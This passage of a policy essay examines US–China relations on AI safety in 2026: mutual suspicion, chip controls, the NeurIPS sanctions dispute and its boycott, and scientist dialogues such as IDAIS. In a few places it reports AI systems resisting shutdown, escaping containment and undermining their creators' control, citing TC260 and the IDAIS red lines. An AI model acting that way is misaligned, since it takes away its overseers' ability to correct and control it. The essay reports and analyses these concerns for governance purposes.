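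The *Global Times* also interviewed three researchers, including Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, and Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen. Xiang said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Liu argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. If Chinese officials think of Anthropic that way, they will treat its safety advice as a move by the American state.

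The third researcher, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. In April 2025 she had argued that the United States and China should rebuild trust to deal with existential risks from AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence. Her two positions are compatible, and the newspaper chose which of her remarks to print. Still, a Chinese supporter of cooperation on this danger appeared publicly as a critic of an American proposal to address it.

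The Chinese government treated the proposal to pace AI development as a plan to hold China back. On the same Monday, Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

The Chinese critics objected more to Amodei's terms than to slowing down. The Economist's *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* (2026) reports that Chinese diplomats had themselves floated the idea of pausing AI development. At Senator Sanders's event in April, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi called on the world to regulate AI and even slow it down. After Amodei's essay, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, told reporters that Beijing would want to know what cooperation on frontier AI safety would consist of if the United States asked for it while restricting China's computing power.

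### Why Chinese strategists distrust such offers

In the nineteenth century, Britain and other powers forced China to sign what Chinese people call the "unequal treaties", which opened its ports and gave foreigners territory and legal rights. Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. According to the article, memory of those treaties makes officials wary of any deal that might slow China's development or keep it in second place.

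American officials have given people in China reasons to see AI safety as an American project. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the American representative for the planned government talks on AI, said in May 2026 that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". According to the Fudan summit analysis, he wanted to put American best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". Shortly before, he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

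Bessent and Anthropic both think talks are more promising when the United States has a large lead. Zhao's account implies that Chinese strategists would be least willing to sign anything then. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in Track II talks, reports that some Chinese observers believe the United States seeks negotiated limits when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Those observers would see an American offer to talk as a sign that China is catching up and a reason to wait for better terms.

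Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts also see joint evaluations of AI models as a possible way for Americans to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. This worry is reasonable even if no American evaluator intends to spy. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that it is hard to separate data for monitoring safety from information that helps to develop AI. Evaluators can check a model much better by examining its code, training data and weights than by only sending it questions and studying its answers. An agreement that allows only questions avoids exposing company secrets, but then each side may doubt the other's promises.

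The same worry extends to chips. Under American rules from January 2026, Nvidia's H200 chips have to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. American officials may see this as a precaution, but the Fudan analysis reports concern in China that someone could tamper with the chips on the way or install a backdoor.

Even genuine restraint by a Western company can look threatening from China. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. It gave access first to about 40 organisations and then to about 150, including NATO. Anthropic saw this as giving defenders time to repair their systems, while Chinese security officials saw a rival's companies and allies getting a powerful hacking tool. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that "certain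 nations and organizations" could now find weaknesses on a large scale, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk.

Many Chinese analysts doubt that an American promise would survive the next election or a hostile Congress. They fear that if China accepted limits, a later US administration could cite those limits as proof that China was hiding something or breaking the rules.

### How much of the concern is home-grown

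China's leaders have warned about uncontrolled AI for years. In July 2023, before the first AI Safety Summit, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition among countries could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 with a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for early warning and emergency response systems, and for rules that keep AI under human control at all times.

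MIRI collected these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the memo does not show how often Chinese leaders play down the danger. The speakers were also addressing international audiences, and calling for caution there commits China to little while making Washington look irresponsible. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China's stated concern was performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, claims that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. China's proposals also ask the West to share AI technology with poorer countries, which would help Beijing diplomatically whether or not AI is dangerous. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, Chinese officials reportedly refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted its chip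 controls.

Technical guidance for Chinese developers is better evidence than speeches that the government takes AI risks seriously. Version 3.0 of TC260's governance framework, from September 2026, warns that AI may improve itself at a speed and in a direction that people cannot predict or control. It also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or broke out of the environments meant to contain them. The government would hardly need this much detail in its guidance to engineers if it only wanted to embarrass Washington.

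Binding rules on Chinese companies would be the strongest evidence that the government takes loss of control seriously. It already has such rules on content, model registration and chatbots that imitate people, but tests for loss of control remain voluntary. Chinese officials therefore seem worried enough to study the problem and warn about it, but not yet worried enough to slow their own companies down. This doesn't mean the warnings are insincere, since many American officials are in the same position.

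Official warnings help Chinese scientists even if the leaders who issue them have mixed motives. A researcher in Shanghai who wants money to study loss of control can now quote Xi and TC260 instead of Amodei. TC260 published its new framework in the same month as the quarrel over Amodei's essay, and the number of Chinese safety papers rose steeply during years of American chip controls. So suspicion of America has not stopped safety work in China. It does more harm to joint projects and to ideas associated with American companies, such as a pause.

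### What reduces the suspicion

Western researchers can start from Chinese documents. A group that wants to compare tests for shutdown resistance, for example, could cite TC260's account of the problem and ask Chinese colleagues how they would measure it. The Chinese participants would then be following their own government's guidance, which is easier to defend to a university or ministry than a foreign research plan.

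The United States would most directly answer the suspicion that AI safety is a trick to slow China by restraining its own companies, for example with a federal rule that delayed unsafe American models. In the unofficial talks that Geopolitechs describes, Chinese experts asked why the United States keeps presenting itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal law on AI. Some said that if Americans are so worried, they should regulate their own companies first. The Americans replied that California has a law on frontier AI, SB 53, and that general consumer-protection rules also apply to AI. This is true, but the Action Plan discourages states from passing such laws, so the reply is unlikely to persuade anyone in Beijing.

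The restraint would have to apply to Americans too. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, and the company withdrew the models from every customer in response. The Fudan researchers joked that Trump and his commerce secretary might have read the pause proposal and acted on it. An order that singles out foreigners supports the belief that American safety measures are really meant to keep technology from others.

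Separating safety from chip policy is harder, because Chinese analysts also connect the two. The Fudan summit analysis calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in talks about AI. Anthropic argued for chip controls and for a pause in separate documents, but readers knew that both came from the same company. It would probably work better for different organisations to handle safety and chip policy. A university group that studies deception in AI models doesn't need to take a position on chip exports, and its Chinese partners are safer if it stays out of the issue.

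International venues also help, because a rule that the United Nations adopts is not an American demand. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese analysts fear that a deal between only the United States and China would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's forum on AI is making progress. American officials prefer direct talks for the practical reason that the two countries hold about 90% of the world's computing power for frontier AI. Moving the discussion to a conference in Shanghai could instead make safety look like a Chinese demand to Americans.

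Even hostile articles in the Chinese press leave some room for cooperation. In June 2026, People's Daily Online (2026), the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, accused American companies and politicians of inventing a "China AI threat". Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in the article, said that the abuse of security arguments had damaged trust and made it harder to cooperate on safety standards and risk assessment. But Chen Qi of Tsinghua, who was also quoted, suggested that the two countries start cooperating in areas that aren't sensitive and build trust from there.

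### Whether to trade chips for goodwill

Supporters of US chip controls have good reasons to oppose dropping them to win China's trust, even if the controls feed the suspicion. Once chips are in Chinese data centres, the United States could not take them back if Beijing suddenly withdrew its goodwill. In 2022 Beijing broke off climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The United States would also give up a large advantage. Anthropic cites an estimate that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

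Beijing launched its drive to make its own chips years before the controls, and would probably continue it if they were dropped. But China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that the controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that China must not depend on other countries.

A partial trial took place around the May 2026 summit, when Washington approved sales of H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none by late May. Trump said that China preferred to develop its own, while the Fudan researchers blamed the American conditions, which included paying the US government a share of the revenue. The offer mainly led to another argument about American motives. The two governments did agree at the summit to resume talks on AI, but nothing suggests that the chip offer secured the agreement.

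The objection to the trade is convincing, but it doesn't justify presenting chip controls as an AI safety measure. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms-control treaties with it. American officials could keep the chip controls, defend them openly as military policy, and leave safety researchers out of it. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends that Washington talk to Beijing but avoid binding commitments. This would protect the American lead but confirm the Chinese belief that Americans want influence over China's AI without accepting limits on their own. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a treaty under which the United States would give up its one-sided controls in return for limits on dangerous AI that bind both countries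 equally.

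## What the contest costs researchers who work across the border

Researchers who work with colleagues in the other country can lose funding, recognition for their papers or permission to travel because of disputes they had no part in. AI safety researchers face the same risks because they publish at the same conferences and need the same visas as other AI researchers. In March 2026, a mistake in a conference handbook led Chinese scientific bodies to call a boycott within two days.

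### The NeurIPS dispute

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the three leading machine learning conferences. Every December, researchers present peer-reviewed papers there and companies recruit staff. A California-based foundation runs it, but China overtook the United States in papers contributed in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. Brian Tse's 2019 plan to bring Chinese researchers into safety workshops at the major AI conferences depends on conferences like NeurIPS.

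On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS foundation published its handbook for authors and reviewers. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that, under the handbook, the foundation could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* quotes the clause, which named the US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) sanctions list and also covered anyone NeurIPS reasonably believed to be affiliated with a listed party. But the handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers many other sanctions as well, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains, so authors could find their employer there even if it was not on the SDN list.

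Reuters reported that the ban seemed to exclude the telecoms company Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC. It also seemed to exclude SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, which are known for facial recognition. The Wire China understood the ban to cover these companies' collaborators too, so a university scientist with one co-author at Huawei also had reason to worry.

On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), the professional body for computer scientists, asked researchers in its field to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. 詹 (2026), in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*, reports that the CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers didn't promptly correct the rule. Chinese universities use that list when deciding promotions and assessing performance. The next day the Chinese Association of Automation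 also called for a boycott and announced plans to remove NeurIPS from its own list.

Individual researchers also withdrew their help. Caixin reports that two Tencent researchers declined senior roles at the conference, and that Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois declined to review papers for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, also refused to review, although she had no tie to a listed institution or a sanctioned country.

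The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, had more money to withhold. Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that CAST first accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". On 27 March it stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected applicants to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. Researchers applying to its programmes could also no longer list papers from the 2026 conference as representative work, but CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese learned society had assessed it.

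NeurIPS reversed the rule later the same day. In an apology on the *2026 Conference* page, the organisers blame a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and say they never intended to go beyond what the law required. They replaced the link and clarified that the restriction applied only to the SDN list.

### What the different lists forbid

The SDN list is the strictest of these American lists. People and organisations in the United States generally can't do business with anyone on it and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters describes it as a programme that Washington often uses against militants and drug traffickers. Other lists are much less restrictive. One Treasury list, of companies linked to China's military and surveillance industries, bars Americans from trading their shares. The Commerce Department's Entity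 List requires a licence to send American technology to listed organisations. Neither list by itself prevents a conference from reviewing a Huawei employee's paper, so NeurIPS could drop the broader rule and still obey the law.

Some reports confused the lists. An AI-generated summary beside Caixin's article puts Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, SMIC and the camera maker Hikvision on the SDN list. If that were right, the correction would not have readmitted any of them. The summary also contradicts Baptista's account that the rule had briefly expanded beyond that list. Tang and Global Times say the SDN list contains about 873 Chinese entities, which may reflect the same confusion. The handbook made this mistake easy because it named one list but linked to a search of several.

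A ban on papers would not have taken any chips or money from Huawei, which could have published the same research elsewhere, but American researchers would have lost the chance to question its authors. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called the original rule "pointless and self-destructive", which seems right for work that its authors will publish anyway. Someone who thinks the contest with China is real could still defend the broader rule, because a conference gives companies expert criticism and a place to recruit, and an American organisation need not offer either to firms that help China's army or police.

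It is less clear whether the law requires even the narrow rule. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. According to Caixin's timeline, the Treasury then allowed ordinary peer review and copy-editing but might still prohibit substantial rewriting or co-authorship. That decision concerned whole countries, so it doesn't settle what a conference may do for a company on the SDN list. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have stated in the handbook whether they had asked the Treasury for an exemption.

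The handbook later became even less helpful. By late November 2026, its section on institutional eligibility only referred readers to the "U.S. State Department Guidelines" (NeurIPS, 2026), although the Treasury runs the SDN list. A Chinese author can't tell from this whether a co-author's employer will cause a problem.

### What happened after the apology

The American mistake lasted four days, but The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its measures after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had helped to run the review process in earlier years said that many of his peers would not submit papers, for fear that people in China would consider it "politically incorrect" and that it would damage their careers. Another researcher couldn't decide whether to submit, because his collaborators worked in different countries and companies and had different constraints. There was no public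 sign by early December that CAST had lifted the measures, which apply only to the 2026 conference and will lapse unless CAST renews them.

National scientific bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese research scientist who was helping to organise NeurIPS 2026, wrote on social media that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". Strong Chinese conferences would be good for science, but they would do less for contact between the two research communities if Chinese scientists attended them instead of international ones, particularly as many Americans hesitate to visit China.

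The CCF seems not to have carried out its threat, which applied only if NeurIPS refused to correct the rule. myhuiban's *Conference Information* still listed NeurIPS with the CCF's top grade, A, in late May, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* did the same in June. Neither is an official CCF page, and either could be out of date.

NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Paris and Atlanta from 9 December, so there are no attendance figures yet. The total number of submissions will be a poor measure of the boycott, because it more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, to over 21,500, and could keep growing even if many Chinese laboratories stayed away.

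Liu Tie-Yan, the founding head of Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, is on the Sydney programme and is due to give an invited talk on 8 December about AI that learns from experience in industry. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) counts him as the first serving academic from a mainland Chinese university or institute to give such a talk at the main venue. His place on the programme shows that the boycott isn't complete, but Liu is a senior figure who spent more than twenty years at Microsoft Research. A doctoral student who depends on CAST money is in a much weaker position.

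IJCAI, another large AI conference, is a better guide to how ordinary researchers respond. The CCF downgraded it from A to B in the months before it met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that researchers in China still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. The conference accepted 541 of them. China also had the most registrations, with 669 against Germany's 667, but the reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the halls. An Bo, a programme vice-chair, said visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants.

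Visas kept more Chinese researchers away from IJCAI than the CCF's grading did. The same may not hold for NeurIPS, because a boycott makes a paper politically risky, while a lower grade makes it less valuable. Still, many of the 4,000 submissions must have come from people who cared more about their field's main conference than about its official grade. The refusals in Guangzhou also suggest that moving conferences out of the United States, as some critics of NeurIPS proposed, would not by itself let everyone attend.

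### The Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill

On 29 April 2026, a month after the NeurIPS dispute, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others attacked the event, and the Washington Post objected to it in an editorial.

The critics' concern about the speakers' official ties was reasonable. Xue advises the State Council and Zeng's institute acts for the city of Beijing, so neither can easily contradict the Chinese government in public. China would also benefit if the United States slowed down while Chinese developers did not. An audience in Congress should know this before weighing their advice.

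However, a rule against inviting anyone with such ties would exclude almost every senior AI safety scientist in China. These ties are also part of the reason to talk to those scientists, because they can take an argument to Chinese officials. Both men had taken up the dangers of AI years before the panel. A host can describe a speaker's government roles and then ask what China requires of its own developers. The answer would test the speaker's sincerity better than a dispute over the invitation.

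The attacks, an example of the securitisation of AI, probably did little harm to Xue and Zeng, who have secure positions at home. But the attacks also showed other American politicians and universities that they might be attacked too if they invited a Chinese scientist.

### The effects of the China Initiative

In 2018 the first Trump administration launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage. The Wire China reported that the programme ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Many cases concerned whether professors had disclosed their Chinese ties and funding, rather than the theft of secrets. The Biden administration closed the programme in February 2022.

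The best-known measure of its effect is a survey by Yu Xie and colleagues, published in 2023 as *Caught in the Crossfire*. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they questioned 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who had tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. They found that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them.

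Fear may have made people either more or less willing to answer the survey, and many who think about leaving never do. The survey also covered all fields, so AI researchers may differ from the average. But avoiding federal grants is a specific change in behaviour that directly limits a scientist's funding, so that answer is more informative than the ones about general feelings.

Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang (2024) studied the publications of American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began investigating foreign ties in 2018. They compared scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China with scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The first group's output fell relative to the second's, most clearly in measures that included how often the papers were cited. Because both groups had foreign partners,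 a general decline in international work can't explain the difference. The pandemic might explain some of it, because it may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

Nobody has run the same comparison for AI safety, but AI researchers describe similar caution. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that people worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at a leading public university in America, whose research is all public, said he was very careful with Chinese colleagues and that "everyone tends to overreact" to be safe. No law forbids most of what these researchers avoid, but an investigation would be so damaging that even a small chance of one is enough to stop a talk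 or a joint paper.

Some of the caution is justified, because governments do use academic contacts to acquire technology, and universities need to know who else pays their staff. Clear disclosure rules can deal with that problem. Vague suspicion mostly discourages honest scientists, who have the most to lose from a false accusation. It is less likely to deter spies, who have good reason to fill in the forms correctly.

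### Fewer joint papers, but continued movement

Joint work between China and the United States has become a smaller part of AI research. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in the Web of Science, a database of academic papers. She found that the two countries' collaboration in AI peaked in 2019 and that researchers increasingly cluster around one country or the other.

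The falling share of joint papers overstates the loss to some extent. Suppose Chinese and American researchers write 100 of 1,000 papers together. If the total doubles to 2,000 and they still write 100 jointly, the joint share falls from 10% to 5%, although no partnership has ended. Chinese output has grown very quickly. The Association for Computing Machinery, a publisher based in New York, says that authors in China led 40% of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025, double the 2020 level.

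The timing of the peak doesn't identify a single cause either. The peak came soon after the China Initiative began, but the pandemic stopped most travel a year later, and the chip controls followed in 2022. Papers also appear months or years after the work starts. Together with the evidence from the life sciences and researchers' accounts of their own behaviour, the figures make it likely that political pressure caused part of the decline, but they can't show how much.

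The movement of people has held up better. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment study led by Damien Ma, based on researchers who had published at NeurIPS, found that Chinese researchers were still moving to the United States. This is good evidence against the claim that the two research communities have separated.

The number of researchers moving from China to America and the number of joint US–China papers can change in opposite directions, because papers are classified by where their authors work. If a Tsinghua graduate stays in Beijing and writes a paper with a Stanford professor, it counts as a joint US–China paper. If she moves to California and they write the same paper, it counts as purely American, so migration rises and the count of joint papers falls. Once in America, she may also avoid writing with her former classmates, because she needs a visa or a grant and doesn't want to explain the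 connection.

Data on authors are also slow to reflect new policies. A researcher who presented a paper at NeurIPS in 2025 may have moved to the United States for a doctorate five years earlier. Any decline that began in 2025 or 2026 would show first in applications. The professor at the public university told The Wire China that he now finds it very hard to get any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. He is only one person at one university, though, and strong students may prefer to go elsewhere.

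The boycott will make the next NeurIPS figures harder to interpret. If researchers in China stayed away in 2026 while Chinese researchers in America submitted as usual, a larger share of the Chinese authors would be living in the United States. That could look like more researchers moving there even if nobody had moved. Analysts will need to check the result against other conferences, such as IJCAI.

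Researchers who move between countries are still valuable to AI safety. A Chinese graduate working in a Californian laboratory can read the Chinese literature and knows whom to ask in Beijing. This helps researchers in China only if the graduate feels free to write to them.

### Limits on travel and on access to models

Chinese authorities have also advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that America might detain them and use them in negotiations. There was no general ban, and Concordia AI's delegation still visited OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026.

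Beijing goes further when it sees a company as strategic. China reportedly barred two executives of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while regulators reviewed Meta's $2 billion purchase of it, according to Reuters. That case concerned an acquisition, not research, but a scientist at a leading Chinese laboratory could still reasonably wonder whether a conference trip would cause trouble with their own government, which a Western host can't protect them from.

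The United States has restricted access to models as well as travel. Sanctions lists restrict dealings with particular organisations, but the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's two newest models restricted access by nationality. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, including those who had moved to America to work there.

A government can have good reasons to limit access to a model that is unusually good at hacking, and a Chinese company could use open access to distil it. But researchers can't test whether a model deceives its users or resists shutdown if they aren't allowed to run it. American AI laboratories employ many foreign nationals, including Chinese citizens who trained in the United States, so an order based on nationality removes some of the people best able to find such faults. An exemption for named researchers working on the developer's premises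 would let them keep testing the model without giving a foreign laboratory access to it.

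## Unofficial dialogues between scientists

In a Track II dialogue, private experts from rival countries discuss a problem their governments find hard to discuss, and hope their conclusions will reach officials. Senior Chinese and Western scientists have held such dialogues on AI since 2023 in the IDAIS meetings, which Meaghan Tobin of the *New York Times* called a rare venue for contact between the two sides. The scientists have repeatedly agreed on what the dangers are and what governments should do about them. It is much harder to tell whether any government has acted differently as a result.

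### How ideas are supposed to reach officials

Organisers start by inviting people who understand the subject and can get officials at home to listen to them. In AI, the people with the technical knowledge are often not the ones officials listen to. A former diplomat may know ministers but not know how to test a model, and the engineers who run such tests work for companies that may not let them attend.

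Participants often meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A scientist can then admit that her laboratory's tests missed a dangerous ability in a model. But if she thinks someone in the room will report her to a ministry or an employer, she will say only what she could say in public.

The group then tries to agree on terms and risks. Xiao (2026) explains in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government in a crisis may mistake another country's technical failure for a deliberate attack. Experts who have already agreed how to tell the two apart could help prevent that, but not if they settle on a phrase that each side understands differently, as can easily happen with *anquan*.

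After a dialogue, the scientists publish a joint statement or brief officials in private. All the signatories have to accept a statement's wording, so it tends to be mild. A private briefing can be franker, but outsiders can't check what anyone said, and the scientists may mistake an official's politeness for agreement.

Finally, an official has to want to act and have the power to do so. Even a convinced official may lose the argument to a colleague in charge of industrial growth, or a quarrel over Taiwan may end all contact.

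If each of these five steps worked 70% of the time, an idea would get through about one time in six. The number is only an illustration, but it shows why organisers hold a series of meetings rather than just one.

### The five IDAIS meetings

Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they wanted a shared understanding of the risks and hoped to inform talks between governments. The details below come from the organisers and, for 2026, from Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

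| Meeting | Hosts | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | FAR.AI, a Berkeley research centre (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation | Registration and audits of advanced models |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum and BAAI | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute | Emergency plans, proof of safety, verification |
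| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI that deceives people or escapes control |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Safe AI Forum, which has hosted every meeting since the first, began as a project of FAR.AI.

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* announced the results of the Ditchley meeting shortly before the Bletchley summit. IDAIS (2023) asked governments to require independent audits of frontier developers and registration of models above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies. The signatories also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. They asked governments to define red lines and immediately shut down every copy of a system that crossed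 one. Nobody can do that once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, and the statement didn't specify where the lines should be.

The scientists filled in that gap five months later. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should:

- be capable of making copies or better versions of itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
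- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Some of these lines are easier to check than others. A laboratory can test whether a model can copy itself to another machine, but there is no agreed measure of "unduly". The lines on copying and cyberattacks forbid the ability itself, so a model could cross them without ever doing harm. To enforce the lines, the scientists suggested giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met common standards.

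On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This description comes from the organisers, who do not name the officials, and it does not show that the officials intended to enforce the red lines.

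In Venice the group moved on from what AI must not do to how governments could check compliance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes three measures. National authorities would agree on incident reports and contingency plans. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis good enough to convince scientists that the design is safe, and early-warning thresholds would trigger stricter scrutiny before a model reached a red line. Governments and donors would also pay for research on verification, so that one country could check another's claims without learning its secrets.

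The Venice signatories also asked states to separate work on AI safety from their competition over AI capabilities. In Beijing, the group had repeated the demand that developers spend a third of their research budget on safety. It replaced this in Venice with a call for independent research funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research.

The scientists' earlier statements were mainly about the future, but at the Shanghai meeting they said that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, according to IDAIS. They called for safety evaluations before and after release, red lines that other countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. They then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Around the same time,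 Concordia AI reports, Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize the year before, met a vice minister of science and Shanghai's Party secretary, one of China's 24 top officials.

The London statement is the most specific of the five. The scientists predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and delay a model's release. They wanted these levels set in a "legal compact" because voluntary promises would not be enough. They also called for compulsory screening of DNA orders and asked developers of open models to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data. They mentioned loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, only as a later danger, and said hacking should serve as a warning of it.

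This change probably reflects both the evidence and the politics. In April 2026, Anthropic had just withheld a model because of its hacking ability, so the danger was easy to explain. Criminals who use AI also threaten both governments, and a joint effort against them wouldn't require either country to admit that the other is ahead.

The English and official Chinese texts of the London statement differ in places. The English text says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese text says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. They also define "non-state actors" differently. The English definition covers non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, and the Chinese one covers anyone who acts without a government's authorisation. A private firm hacking for a government with its authorisation would be a non-state actor under the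 English definition but not under the Chinese one. This difference would matter a great deal if governments turned the text into an agreement.

### Other channels

IDAIS is one of many dialogues. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, but only two of them focused on frontier AI safety and governance.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, first headed by Fu Ying, began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. The dialogue has concentrated on military uses of AI, so it needs people who know how armies behave in a crisis more than people who train models. Defence and foreign ministries are the obvious readers for its conclusions, but it is less clear which ministry should receive a paper on deceptive models.

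Xiao Qian, who works at the same Tsinghua centre, described the subjects of the US–China Track II talks in May 2026, as President Trump prepared to visit Beijing. They included loss of control, cyberattacks that use AI, the combination of AI and biology, clarifying terms, and confidence-building measures (voluntary steps, such as a hotline, that make misunderstanding less likely). Xiao had seen that experts on both sides had similar concerns, whatever their politics. Her account suggests that the agenda has widened since Concordia's count, though she doesn't say how many dialogues there are or how much time is spent on each subject.

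Some meetings deal with one practical problem. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Scientists can more easily hand such a narrow problem over to officials, because each government already has people who handle crises.

Chinese institutions have also set up their own forums. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Shanghai district government and others proposed the West Bund Dialogue in July 2024 to promote action on AI safety in China and discussion with foreigners. Its co-sponsors include Huawei and a SenseTime research institute, so it involves companies, which IDAIS mostly lacks. After the NeurIPS dispute, however, an American university might hesitate to send anyone to a forum they sponsor.

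### What Pugwash achieved in the Cold War

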